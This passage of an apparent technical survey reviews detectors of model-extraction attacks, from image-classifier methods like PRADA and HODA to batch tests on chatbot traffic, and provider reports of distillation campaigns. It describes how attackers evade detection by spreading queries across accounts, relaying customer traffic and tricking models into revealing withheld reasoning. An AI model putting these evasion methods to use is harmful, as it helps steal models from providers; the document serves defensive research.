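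Overlap between the collections explains the difference. Of the Caltech256 labels, 42% also appear in ImageNet, compared with 1% of the bird labels and none of the labels in the other three. If a category is in both collections, an attacker's photograph of it looks like one a customer would send, so the detector can't infer the sender's purpose from the picture. Atli and colleagues conclude that such detection works for narrow models but not general ones. They argue that in the worst case, where the attacker has pictures from the same source as the training data, no detector of unfamiliar inputs could do better than chance. A general-purpose language model, which accepts text on any subject, is probably closer to Caltech256 than to traffic signs.

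Sadeghzadeh and colleagues consider it unrealistic to train a detector on the same kind of images the attacker uses, because a provider would not have them. Atli and colleagues had already partly addressed this objection by also testing their ImageNet-trained detector on an attacker who used a different collection, OpenImages. The results barely changed, with 61% and 59% on Caltech256 and at least 93% elsewhere.

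Weak evidence about single pictures can add up. Suppose a provider ran the Caltech256 detector on windows of 100 pictures and raised an alarm whenever it flagged at least 54. On average, it would flag 63 pictures in an attack window and 44 in an honest one. If the pictures in a window were independent, the alarm would catch about 98% of attack windows and wrongly flag about 3% of honest ones. But a real customer's pictures are not independent. An honest customer who sends only photographs of one object that the detector wrongly flags would set off the alarm nearly every time.

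### Comparing a window with the training data

Four later detectors judge a whole window of queries by measuring how far its pictures depart from the model's training data. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, built VarDetect around a variational autoencoder. This network compresses each picture into a short code, here 32 numbers, and reconstructs the picture from it. They trained the autoencoder on the classifier's own training pictures and on the same pictures mixed with random noise, with a penalty that pushed the codes of the two groups apart. VarDetect needs no examples of attacks because the noisy pictures take their place.

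VarDetect keeps the last 100 queries from each account and compares their codes with those of the training pictures. It measures the difference by the maximum mean discrepancy, ‖mean φ(*a*) − mean φ(*b*)‖, where *a* ranges over the query codes, *b* over the training codes, and φ turns each code into a long list of features. If both sets come from the same distribution, this value approaches zero as the number of samples grows. In tests on clothing, house numbers and traffic signs, a threshold of 0.5 separated every attack from honest use, including attacks that used ImageNet photographs. VarDetect also did not flag honest users who sent pictures from categories the model had never seen, such as a new type of sign.

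ImageNet photographs were an easy test because they look very different from traffic signs. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues tested VarDetect against someone copying a CIFAR-10 classifier with pictures from CIFAR-100, a related collection of small photographs in 100 categories. VarDetect caught under 1% of the attack windows with windows of 100 queries and 74% with windows of 500.

The HODA detector measures how hard each picture is for the model to classify. The provider saves copies of the classifier at several stages of training and runs each new query through all of them. A picture's hardness is the number of the first copy after which the predicted label stops changing. With five copies, numbered 0 to 4, a picture labelled "cat, dog, dog, dog, dog" has hardness 1, and one labelled "cat, dog, cat, frog, dog" has hardness 4. Pictures like those in the training data mostly get a stable label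 early, while attack pictures seldom do.

HODA counts how many of an account's queries fall at each level and compares the resulting histogram with that of honest pictures. The distance between the two is 1 minus their correlation. For example, if honest pictures are spread over the five levels as 70%, 12%, 8%, 6% and 4%, and the queries in an account's window as 15%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 25%, the correlation is −0.64 and the distance is 1.64. HODA's threshold is the largest distance found among 40,000 random samples of honest pictures. It was 0.044 for the five-copy version with windows of 100 queries on CIFAR-10.

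With windows of 100 queries and 11 saved copies of the model, HODA caught every attack window on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, including those from Knockoff Nets, with a false positive rate of 0.02%. On Caltech256, where the single-picture detector of Atli and colleagues had failed, it caught 97% to 100% of attack windows using only 50 or 100 queries per window. The attacker used ImageNet photographs in both studies, so part of the improvement must come from pooling queries. However, HODA has to run every query through five or 11 models, which would be a heavy computing burden for a provider of large language models.

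Yao and colleagues' detector, FDINet, compares activations inside the classifier. For each class, the provider chooses anchors, which are training pictures that the model labels with high confidence. At each of five layers, FDINet measures the distance between a new query's activations and those of each anchor in the predicted class, so 100 anchors give 500 distances. A small neural network uses these distances to judge the query, and FDINet averages the results over a window of queries.

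With windows of 50 queries, FDINet detected 80% to 100% of attack windows across six attacks and four classifiers, with false positive rates of at most about 4%. PRADA could only score zero in the same comparison, since it does not run its test until it has more than 100 distances. A more serious concern is that, for three of the four classifiers, the natural-photograph attacks drew on the same public collection as the examples of suspicious traffic used to train FDINet's verdict network, though not on the same pictures. For the fourth, a face classifier, the collections differed, and FDINet still caught 84% of Knockoff Nets windows of 50 queries and 93% of windows of 500.

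FDINet also compares pairs of accounts to find attackers who split their queries across accounts. If a statistical test finds no significant difference between two accounts' average distances from the anchors, FDINet treats them as colluding. Yao and colleagues report over 91% accuracy in simulations with 100 clients. The test would also match two honest users with the same habits, so it seems most useful when there is another reason to suspect an account.

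Mei, Zhang and colleagues removed the need for attack examples while keeping the use of internal activations. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, store the last activations before the classifier's output for an account's recent queries. They sort these vectors by predicted class, compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of each group, and compare them with the mean and covariance of the training pictures in that class. The squared Fréchet distance between the two is

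‖μ<sub>r</sub> − μ<sub>a</sub>‖² + tr[Σ<sub>r</sub> + Σ<sub>a</sub> − 2(Σ<sub>r</sub>Σ<sub>a</sub>)<sup>1/2</sup>]

where *r* marks the reference data, *a* marks the account, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a single number instead of a vector, this reduces to (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)². If a class has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in training, and an account's pictures of that class have mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1.5, the distance is 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5. The account's score is the average over classes, weighted by how many of its queries fall in each.

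Judging each class separately helps the detector avoid flagging honest users with narrow interests. Queries from someone who sends only three of the ten digits differ greatly from the training data as a whole, and a version of the detector that ignored classes did badly on such users. A window of 64 vectors with 256 numbers each takes only 64 kilobytes of storage.

Mei and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of honest queries were wrongly flagged. On four of five classifiers, the method caught every attack query with windows of eight to 32 queries. On CIFAR-100, attacked with CIFAR-10 pictures, it caught 89% and needed a window of 256. When honest users' pictures came from a different source than the training data, detection was still 98% to 99% on CIFAR-10 but fell to between 85% and 92% on handwritten digits. Mei and colleagues state that the method assumes honest queries are, on the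 whole, more similar to the training data than malicious ones.

That assumption has hardly been tested on real customers. The false positive rates for all these detectors come from simulated users, whose queries are usually drawn at random from the test pictures that accompany the training data. Mei and colleagues call this practice overly idealised. PRADA's trouble with the approaching car suggests how much these rates could change when honest queries come in related series.

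### Measuring what a user could have learned

*Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017), which predates PRADA, estimates how much of the model each user's queries have revealed, whatever the queries look like. Its experiments cover only decision trees, which use a series of yes-or-no questions to sort each input into one of several leaves, each with a label.

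One version of their monitor trains its own tree on a user's queries and the replies, as a thief would. It measures what that tree has learned by information gain, the amount by which the tree reduces uncertainty about the labels of a validation set:

Gain = Entropy(*S*) − Σ (|*S*<sub>*l*</sub>| / |*S*|) × Entropy(*S*<sub>*l*</sub>)

Here *S* is the validation set and *S*<sub>*l*</sub> is the part of it that ends in leaf *l*. Entropy is zero when all labels are the same and, for two labels, highest when they are evenly mixed. Suppose the validation set has 50 examples labeled "approve" and 50 labeled "refuse", so its entropy is 1 bit. The monitor's tree sorts them into two leaves of 50, each with 45 examples of one label and 5 of the other. Each leaf has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. If the owner's tree separates the labels perfectly, its gain is 1 bit, and the monitor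 reports an extraction status of 53%. The monitor warns the owner when the status exceeds a chosen level.

The other version measures input coverage and stores much less. For every leaf, the monitor records the lowest and highest value of each input feature that the user has queried. These ranges form a box, and the extraction status depends on how much of each class's region the user's boxes fill. If a leaf covers ages 20 to 60 and incomes from $0 to $100,000, and a user has queried ages 30 to 50 and incomes from $25,000 to $75,000, the box fills a quarter of the leaf. The measure is crude, since two queries at opposite corners of a leaf would make the whole leaf count as covered.

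Both versions can combine users. The monitor repeatedly adds the user who raises the joint figure most, until the group reaches the chosen size. In a simulation with ten attackers, after each had made 1,000 queries, the extraction status was 28% for a single user, 51% for a group of three and 69% for a group of five. This is an advantage over PRADA, which judges each client separately.

Honest users also learn about the model, which makes them hard to distinguish from thieves. Yao and colleagues adapted the monitor to neural networks by training a proxy copy on each client's queries. They found that it gave honest clients high scores because their ordinary pictures were good training material. Clients who sent synthetic pictures got very low scores, although one of those attacks produced good copies in the same paper. This kind of measure is better suited to limiting total exposure than to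 identifying thieves.

### Judging queries without accounts

Attackers can evade detectors that depend on an account's history by opening many accounts. Atli and colleagues avoided this problem by judging each image separately. *SAME* (2023) also judges each query separately, by checking how well an autoencoder can reconstruct it when part of it is hidden.

The most recent design of this type is *FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026). It uses a flow model, a generative network that learns a reversible path between pictures and random noise, so it can compute how likely a picture is under the training data. FlowGuard blocks a query whose likelihood falls below a threshold set from honest examples. Schwarzer and colleagues designed it for systems that detect intrusions into power grids, but tested it on CIFAR-10 pictures.

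One test of FlowGuard compared 200 attack queries with 200 honest ones for each of two attacks that generate pictures from noise. FlowGuard caught 96.5% and 100% of the attack queries, whether they came from one account or 100. PRADA's detection rate fell from about 84% with one account to zero with 100. This contrast is less informative than it looks, because spreading 200 queries over 100 accounts leaves two for each, too few for PRADA to start. Fifty thousand queries, a common number for these attacks, would leave 500 per account, enough for PRADA to run. With 1,000 accounts, though, each would send only 50, and PRADA would again never start.

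FlowGuard also flagged 34 of the 200 honest queries (17%). A service that blocked ordinary requests at that rate would soon lose customers, so a provider would have to lower the threshold or pool the scores over a window. Pooling over all traffic would not require identifying accounts, but it would dilute the signal from a small attack. Schwarzer and colleagues ran each test once and did not try natural photographs, which have no obvious reason to get a low likelihood when they resemble the training data. Schwarzer and colleagues also note that flow models and similar networks sometimes rate unfamiliar pictures as more likely than familiar ones.

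### The designs side by side

| Detector | Unit judged | What it compares | What the provider must store | Attack examples needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain (Kesarwani and colleagues) | Account or group | A tree trained on the user's queries, with the owner's tree | All queries and replies, and a validation set | No |
| Input coverage (Kesarwani and colleagues) | Account or group | Ranges of inputs the user has queried, with the size of each class's region | Lowest and highest value per feature and leaf | No |
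| PRADA | Account, after more than 100 distances | Distances between its queries, with a bell curve | Many of each account's pictures | No |
| Single-picture classifier (Atli and colleagues) | Query | The picture, with training pictures and public ones | The classifier only | Yes, public pictures as stand-ins |
| SEAT | Account | Its queries with each other, through an encoder | Encoded queries and the encoder | No recorded attacks |
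| VarDetect | Window of 100 from one account | Autoencoder codes, with those of the training data | Recent queries for each account, and the autoencoder | No, noisy pictures instead |
| HODA | Window of 50 to 200 from one account | How hard the queries are, with honest pictures | Five or 11 counts per account, and as many saved models | No |
| FDINet | Window of 50 or 500 from one account | Activations at five layers, with those of anchor pictures | Anchors and a small network | Yes, public pictures as stand-ins |
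| Account-aware distribution discrepancy | Window of 8 to 256 from one account | Final activations in each class, with training data | Recent vectors for each account, and class statistics | No |
| FlowGuard | Query | Likelihood, with a threshold from honest data | The flow model only | No |

Most of these designs can work without recorded attacks, but every detector in the table from VarDetect onwards treats queries as honest if they resemble the training data. This makes sense for a traffic-sign classifier. A large language model, however, learns from text on nearly every subject, so almost any readable prompt would pass, including the prompts of a distillation campaign. A provider would need to compare queries with reference traffic from real users instead, and the definition of honest use would then be only as good as that traffic.

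## How well does detection work on language-model traffic?

On language-model traffic, a detector's results depend heavily on the source of its reference traffic. Liu and colleagues took most of their honest prompts from standard research datasets and report almost no errors. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) used logs of real chatbot conversations. Khilar's detector caught crude campaigns when the attackers held a large share of the accounts, but no detector in the study worked when that share was as small as it would probably be on a commercial service. Both studies cover only text prompts, not requests for activations or gradients.

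### Judging prompts in batches

An extraction prompt usually looks ordinary. Liu and colleagues tested attacks that send Wikipedia-like sentences, reading-comprehension questions or medical questions, any of which a customer might send. They checked two detection methods that score each prompt separately. DATE is a network trained to recognise odd text, and the Mahalanobis distance measures how far a prompt lies from the average one, allowing for normal variation. Given one extraction prompt and one honest prompt, DATE rated the extraction prompt as odder 49.5% of the time, which is no better than chance. For the Mahalanobis distance, the figure was 70.1%.

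A batch of prompts contains more evidence than a single prompt. If 2% of a service's prompts are about medicine, a window of 1,500 honest prompts would contain about 30 medical ones, usually between 20 and 40. If an attacker's medical questions made up 5% of the window, the count would rise to about 104, even if each question looked normal. This calculation treats honest prompts as independent, but one medical student revising for an exam could send enough related questions to produce the same count.

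### The maximum mean discrepancy test

Liu and colleagues measure the difference between batches with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which VarDetect also uses on its picture codes. A sentence encoder turns each prompt into an embedding, in this case one vector that represents the meaning of the whole prompt. A function *k* then gives any two prompts a similarity, which is 1 when their embeddings are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If *x* and *x*′ are different prompts from an honest batch, and *y* and *y*′ are different prompts from the incoming window, then

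MMD² = mean *k*(*x*, *x*′) + mean *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × mean *k*(*x*, *y*)

MMD² is the average similarity within the honest batch, plus the average similarity within the window, minus twice the average similarity between the two. For example, honest prompts might have an average similarity of 0.5 to each other. An attacker's prompts, which all concern one subject, might average 0.8 with each other but only 0.3 with the honest prompts. MMD² is then 0.5 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.7. For a second honest batch, all three averages would be about 0.5, so MMD² would be about 0.

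The detector compares each window with 20 honest batches and averages the results. Its threshold is the 95th percentile of distances between honest batches. It flagged 0.3% of honest windows, rather than the 5% this threshold would suggest, probably because an average of 20 comparisons varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold.

Diluting the attack with other traffic quickly weakens the signal. If the attacker sends a share ρ of the prompts in a window, the window's average embedding moves only that fraction of the way towards the attacker's, and MMD² falls to about ρ² of its value for a pure attack, or 1/400 at a 5% share. Random variation in MMD² shrinks as 1/*n*, where *n* is the window size, so detection depends roughly on ρ²*n*. By this rule, an attacker with 2.5% of the traffic would be as visible in 6,000 prompts as one with 5% is in 1,500.

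Detection also depended heavily on window size in the experiments. In tests on five pairings of extraction prompts with honest ones, enlarging the window from 100 to 1,500 prompts raised the detection rate from 1.2% to 74.4% when extraction prompts made up 5% of the traffic, and from 4.8% to 93.6% when they made up 10%. A research project that sends a few hundred prompts a month would take several months to fill a window of 1,500.

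### Results on fourteen pairs

In their main test, Liu and colleagues used 14 pairs, each matching one source of extraction prompts with one source of honest prompts. The extraction prompts came from four published attacks. Three of these copy models that perform one task, such as answering questions about a passage or judging whether a film review is positive, and the researchers paired them with honest prompts from datasets for such tasks. The fourth collects medical knowledge from a GPT model, and they paired it with medical conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. They kept 80% of the honest prompts as reference traffic and took their honest test windows from the other 20%. For each pair they tested 50 honest windows, 50 pure attack windows and 50 mixed windows in each setting, and repeated everything with three random seeds.

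They also adapted six older methods to text by running them on the same embeddings and setting their thresholds from the same honest prompts. The table gives the results for MMD and three of the older methods.

| Detector | Honest windows flagged | Caught at 5% attacker share | At 10% | At 25% | At 50% | Pure attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
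| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 99.0% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 66.3% | 77.8% |

The Mahalanobis distance caught more of the most diluted attacks, but it also flagged about 142 of every 1,000 honest windows, compared with three for MMD. Lowering the MMD threshold also catches more diluted attacks, with fewer false alarms than the Mahalanobis distance. On the five pairs used for the window-size test, moving the threshold from the 95th to the 90th percentile raised detection at a 5% share from 74.4% to 83.6%, and the false positive rate from zero to 1.6%.

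PRADA and SEAT did even worse in their original form. PRADA flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, and SEAT flagged 14.3% of honest users and 15.0% of attackers. Text attackers do not make the fixed-step changes that PRADA detects in images, and real users' prompts may not produce the bell curve it expects from honest use. The adapted PRADA improved by about 30 percentage points, averaged over the attacker shares, when Liu and colleagues let it flag unusually high scores as well as unusually low ones. This suggests that extraction text can look either more regular or less regular than honest text.

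The MMD results depend on clean reference traffic. When Liu and colleagues contaminated the reference pool with 1% extraction prompts, the detection rate at a 5% attacker share fell from 59.7% to 31.0%, though pure attacks remained easy to catch. When extraction prompts made up 5% of the pool, the detector flagged 62.7% of honest windows because they differed from the contaminated pool. A provider could therefore mistake contamination for a sudden rise in extraction.

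Liu and colleagues also tested one attack that used prompts chosen to resemble honest ones, on the task of judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. When the attacker's share was 5%, detection fell from 84% to 70%, but the accuracy of the attacker's copy also fell, from 76% to 67%. Detection stayed at 100% for shares of 10% or more. They describe this test as representative, not exhaustive, and note that a stronger attacker could paraphrase prompts or select from a larger pool.

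### Real conversations and colluding accounts

Khilar considers a provider that cannot link an attacker's accounts by payment details or IP address and has only the prompts. The study also uses WildChat, but takes traffic on all subjects and treats each hashed IP address as an account. Khilar designed the detectors on about a million prompts from 98,331 addresses over 56 weeks, then froze the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024, with thresholds set from earlier weeks only. This guards against tuning the detectors to fit the test data.

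The simulated attacker controls 50 accounts, which replace honest ones in the log. Each sends as many prompts as a typical honest account that week, about 33, for a total of about 1,640. In the simplest campaigns, the prompts come from a public training dataset, such as MetaMathQA (mathematics problems) or Magicoder (programming tasks). Khilar's monitor looks for accounts that are unusual as a group.

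1. The monitor embeds every prompt and condenses each account's prompts into a fingerprint, a vector that reflects which subjects the account keeps returning to.
2. It adjusts the fingerprints using the previous four weeks of traffic, so that an account with ordinary prompts looks like random noise.
3. It multiplies the fingerprints of every pair of accounts. The product is large when both accounts lean towards the same unusual subjects. The top eigenvector of the matrix of products then picks out the accounts with the strongest shared lean.
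4. It scores this group by comparing how concentrated the prompts are at a coarse scale and at a fine one. Honest groups often send near-duplicates, such as a shared template, which raises the fine-scale figure. A group that covers one subject without many near-duplicates gets a high score.
5. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds nearly all the scores from whole past weeks.

Khilar calls this the two-scale test. A weakness in its third step is that the matrix also includes the product of each account with itself. Suppose a student who asks only about calculus has the fingerprint (4, 0), and three colluding accounts each have (0, 2). The student's product with itself is 16. The nine products among the colluders are all 4, which gives them a combined strength (an eigenvalue) of 12, so the monitor picks the student. A variant called hollowed selection removes the self-products and scales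 all fingerprints to the same length. The colluders then have a strength of 2 and the student has 0. (The real method also subtracts the week's average fingerprint.)

The next table shows how often three detectors caught each campaign in 24 test weeks from the development data. A detection counts only if the detector raised no alarm on the same week without the campaign. The MMD column shows results from Khilar's rerun of the test by Liu and colleagues, and the per-account column shows results from a test applied to each account separately.

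| Campaign | Two-scale test | MMD | Per-account test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics dataset | 93% | 60% | 1% or less |
| Programming dataset | 62% | 32% | 0% |
| Broad set of instructions (Alpaca) | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Narrow cluster of real users' prompts | 12% | 27% | 0% |
| Random real users' prompts | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Honest weeks flagged (target 1%) | 0.7% | 11.6% | 5.3% |

On the 17 unseen weeks, the two-scale test caught the mathematics campaign 86% of the time, and hollowed selection caught it every time. Both had false positive rates of about 2%, twice the target. Repeating the test with a different sentence encoder gave the same detection rates.

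The per-account test failed even though each colluding account's prompts all came from one dataset. This is largely because many honest users also use a chatbot for one purpose. An account that sends 33 mathematics problems is therefore not rare enough to justify an alarm, and a threshold that avoids flagging such users also misses the colluders. It is more unusual for fifty accounts to all turn to similar problems in the same week.

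In successful alarms from the two-scale test, 94% to 100% of the flagged accounts were colluders, but the test flagged only 12% to 31% of all the colluders. When Khilar assumed that the provider already knew 30% of the colluding accounts, a search for accounts with similar fingerprints recovered 96% to 100% of them. That figure is optimistic because the search used the campaign's true size and a threshold chosen using the test results.

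The colluders made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in these windows. Khilar also tried shares of 0.4% to 2.5%, in populations of 1,000 and 2,500 accounts, and found no detector that caught campaigns reliably while keeping false alarms near the target. In larger populations, built by combining accounts from different weeks, the two-scale test's detection rate fell from 100% to zero as the colluders' share fell from 20% to 0.5%. The full set of colluders would still have scored above the threshold at every population size, but the monitor no longer picked out the right accounts, so a better search might restore some of the lost detection.

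Real campaigns could easily fall below these shares. On a service with more than 960,000 active accounts, even the 24,000 accounts in the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February would make up less than 2.5%. Honest benchmark runs also set off the monitor, and attackers can weaken it by padding their traffic or starting slowly.

### Why the two studies disagree

In the tests by Liu and colleagues, MMD flagged 0.3% of honest windows and caught every attack that made up at least a quarter of the traffic. In Khilar's rerun, it flagged 11.6% of honest weeks and missed 40% of the mathematics campaigns. Neither dilution nor window size explains the worse results. Khilar's colluders held 14% to 50% of the accounts, and the windows had 64 to 364 accounts with about 33 prompts each, or roughly 2,000 to 12,000 prompts, more than Liu and colleagues used.

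Honest traffic is the more likely reason. Liu and colleagues drew their honest windows at random from the same collection as the reference traffic, so they compared film reviews with film reviews, while the extraction prompts often came from a different kind of text. Random draws also break up groups of users who ask about the same thing at the same time, and real traffic contains many such groups. Khilar gives the examples of hundreds of students asking about the same problems before a homework deadline and a company whose scripts send templated prompts from several accounts. A campaign can be detected only if it stands out more than the most distinctive honest group of the week, a limit that Khilar calls the benign-coordination barrier.

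Real traffic also changes over time. When Khilar set thresholds once, using early weeks, the detectors flagged 12% of later honest weeks instead of the intended 1%. Comparing each week with recent whole weeks brought the two-scale test back near its target, but the other detectors flagged 2.9% to 14.2% of honest weeks. Liu and colleagues warn that drift could make their reference traffic out of date, but their experiments did not include drift.

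The 0.3% false positive rate is also less certain than its 2,100 honest windows suggest, because they are repeated samples from a limited stock of prompts. Khilar similarly found no false alarms in 960 windows, but these covered only 24 different weeks. Windows from the same week share most of their traffic, so Khilar treats each week as one independent test and concludes only that the true rate is probably below about 12%.

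Neither result transfers directly to a research programme. Khilar's logs contain consumer chat, and even there the amount of coordination among honest users varied. One measure of coordination is the ratio of the strongest shared pattern among accounts to the strongest pattern left after shuffling. It was 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in the later ones. Khilar therefore recommends that a provider measure coordination among honest users in its own logs before relying on any detector.

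### How providers found real campaigns

Providers know much more about their customers than the wording of their prompts. Anthropic used internet addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other firms to attribute the February campaigns to particular companies. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's public product plans, and Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

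Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further campaigns between March and July. The table shows the four with enough published figures to calculate daily use per account. The averages are approximate, and the Alibaba row gives figures for that campaign's busiest day.

| Company | Requests | Accounts | Average per account per day | What the requests contained |
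|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Nearly 3 million in a day | Over 3,500 | About 850 | A fixed prompt telling Claude to write out its reasoning |
| Zhipu | 770,609 in ten days | 273 | About 280 | Captured reasoning, sent back to Claude for cleaning |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 in 20 days | Over 1,500 | About 13 | Xiaomi's own users' conversations, replayed through Claude |
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 in ten days | 5,380 | About 6 | Live requests from Moonshot's customers, forwarded to Claude |

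Alibaba's accounts would stand out by volume alone, and a string that appears in every request is easy to search for. Khilar writes that the fixed prompt linked the accounts. Anthropic describes the prompt but does not explain how it linked the accounts. After Anthropic banned a first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

Moonshot's relay is much harder to recognise from the log. Six requests a day is light use, and the requests came from real customers' tasks. Khilar argues that if forwarded requests follow the same distribution as requests from a provider's own users, no monitor that relies only on prompts can tell them apart. Anthropic uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to identify accounts that belong to proxy services, which resell access, and then tries to attribute the traffic to an organisation. It also runs classifiers trained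 to recognise extraction requests. The report does not state which of these methods exposed the relay.

Some extraction techniques leave an exact trace in the provider's logs. Claude returns a reference to its raw reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, and later requests in the conversation can use that reference. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning. Because the provider issues every reference, it can use its logs to identify one that reappears in a different session. A simple rule could flag this without comparing distributions, though it would need to allow for customers who resume a conversation. Another laboratory, which Anthropic does not name, sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for obtaining the reasoning, and then used the successful tricks at scale. Those first requests would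 look much like a security researcher's tests of the model's safeguards.

OpenAI faced a similar attack. Its report *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. The operators manipulated exchanges with the model so that it reproduced reasoning that OpenAI withholds from users, but they did not break OpenAI's encryption or reach stored conversations. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for parts of the campaign but offered no hard evidence, so outsiders cannot judge the attribution.

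The advisory that the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued on 8 September covers more providers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies accuse six Chinese companies of using millions of requests to extract material from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the advisory the US government's most detailed public account so far. The signals the advisory recommends, including new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, are better suited to detecting campaigns like Alibaba's than a relay that sends six requests per account.

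The disclosures cannot show what share of campaigns providers detect, because they count only those that providers found. They also give little idea of how many honest users providers ban by mistake. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes the company's efforts to disrupt coordinated campaigns. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news article about that statement, reports that OpenAI has banned thousands or even tens of thousands of accounts in a week, sometimes removing whole networks at once. Removing a network stops the attacker from switching accounts, but an honest user wrongly linked to the network can lose their account too.

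Less than two weeks earlier, people had complained on social media about a wave of OpenAI bans. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) reports that many of those affected had resold or shared access, but some said they had used their accounts normally, including one who only read academic papers with the free version. OpenAI had not explained the bans when the article appeared, so they may have been unrelated to distillation. The article also describes an earlier case in which OpenAI banned a security researcher for reverse engineering, then apologised and restored the account 11 days later.

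### Research and education accounts

In February, Anthropic wrote that attackers most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up schemes to set up fraudulent accounts, and that it had tightened verification for all three. It did not give numbers or link any of the three campaigns it named to a particular programme. Moonshot's accounts came through several routes, which made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation.

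Anthropic's September report focuses instead on proxy services that open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, and that also use API keys stolen from legitimate companies and individuals. It does not list research programmes among the routes used for distillation. Stricter verification may have pushed attackers towards proxies, or the later campaigns may have needed more accounts than such programmes could supply.

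The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in a February memo to American lawmakers, named university research laboratories and Chinese model providers as using its models in ways that would greatly help someone build a competitor. Ordinary academic work could fit that description, since researchers often collect model outputs in bulk and train small models on them. Users also reported losing accounts in November, including student-verified ones, though the article does not establish why.

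Anthropic's February and September reports describe the theft of text and reasoning, not of activations or gradients. Payment records and network addresses helped detect the attackers because they were hiding their identities. An approved researcher has a verified identity and a single legitimate account, so the same checks would reveal a stolen key more readily than a dishonest researcher.

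## How can the detectors be adapted to activation and gradient endpoints?

No one appears to have published a test of an extraction detector on logs of activation, gradient or intervention requests. The closest review, *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), covers 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, including gradients. It finds only partial or indirect evidence that query limits and auditing stop such extraction, and little work on interfaces to language models.

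Some detectors use a model's internals, but the services they protect don't return those internals to users. FDINet and Mei and colleagues' detector compare activations that the provider computes for itself, and *Model-Guardian* (2025) similarly uses gradients to judge image queries. A detector for endpoints that give access to internals therefore exists only as a design, based on results from image classifiers, chat traffic and services that sell embeddings. It could measure the prompts, the shape of each request, the vectors a user supplies and the vectors the endpoint returns.

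### The prompts

The batch tests for chat traffic would run unchanged on researchers' prompts, but they would miss many attacks. An attacker can solve for a matrix with as few as five prompts of any text, and one who supplies vectors can send the same prompt every time.

The provider would also have little reference traffic. With 40 research projects, it could not set a threshold that flags only 1% of honest ones, because the most unusual of the 40 falls at only about the 97th or 98th percentile. Splitting each project's history into many windows helps less than it seems to, because windows from the same project resemble each other.

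*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) proposes watching for successive prompts that differ by only one or two tokens, and for users whose replies vary unusually little. It is about text services, and its example is an attacker who sends about 50,000 legal scenarios to copy a legal-advice service. Researchers who use activation patching often choose pairs of prompts that differ by one word, so a rule against near-identical prompts would often flag them.

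Prompts are probably most useful for checking a project against its stated plan.

### The shape of the request

The provider knows the model's architecture, so it can list every pair of quantities that a single matrix connects. A simple rule could flag any request for both quantities in a pair, such as a feed-forward block's hidden activations and the block's output. The rule would need no reference traffic and would apply from the first request.

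Gradient requests need a similar rule that considers what the user differentiates. At the final matrix, each logit is a linear function of the incoming vector, so its gradient with respect to that vector is one row of the matrix, whatever the prompt. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 32,000 such requests return the whole matrix without any algebra. The log must therefore record both the output being differentiated and the vector it is differentiated with respect to, so that the provider can flag any gradient where only a matrix multiplication separates the two.

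Query volume is harder to interpret when an endpoint returns gradients, because they can reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack on a CIFAR-10 image classifier in which gradients cut the queries needed for a copy with 81% accuracy from 20 million to 2.5 million. In that setting, a query limit based on attacks without gradients would have been eight times too high.

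Honest requests can be very large. To train detectors of false statements, *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) saved the last token's activations at all 32 layers of a model of width 4,096, for up to 96 steps of each reply. At 16-bit precision, that is up to about 25 megabytes per prompt. The weights of a model with 7 billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes at the same precision, so about 560 prompts of that size would return more bytes than the whole model contains. A small byte total can therefore rule out a complete copy, but a large one is only weak evidence of extraction.

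### The vectors a user supplies

PRADA looks for attackers who repeatedly change an input by the same distance. It works poorly on text, because words do not change by small, equal amounts and the distance between two prompts depends on the encoder used to measure it. It should work better on the vectors that users supply in interventions, which are continuous, like pixel values, so an attacker can change them by exactly the same distance every time.

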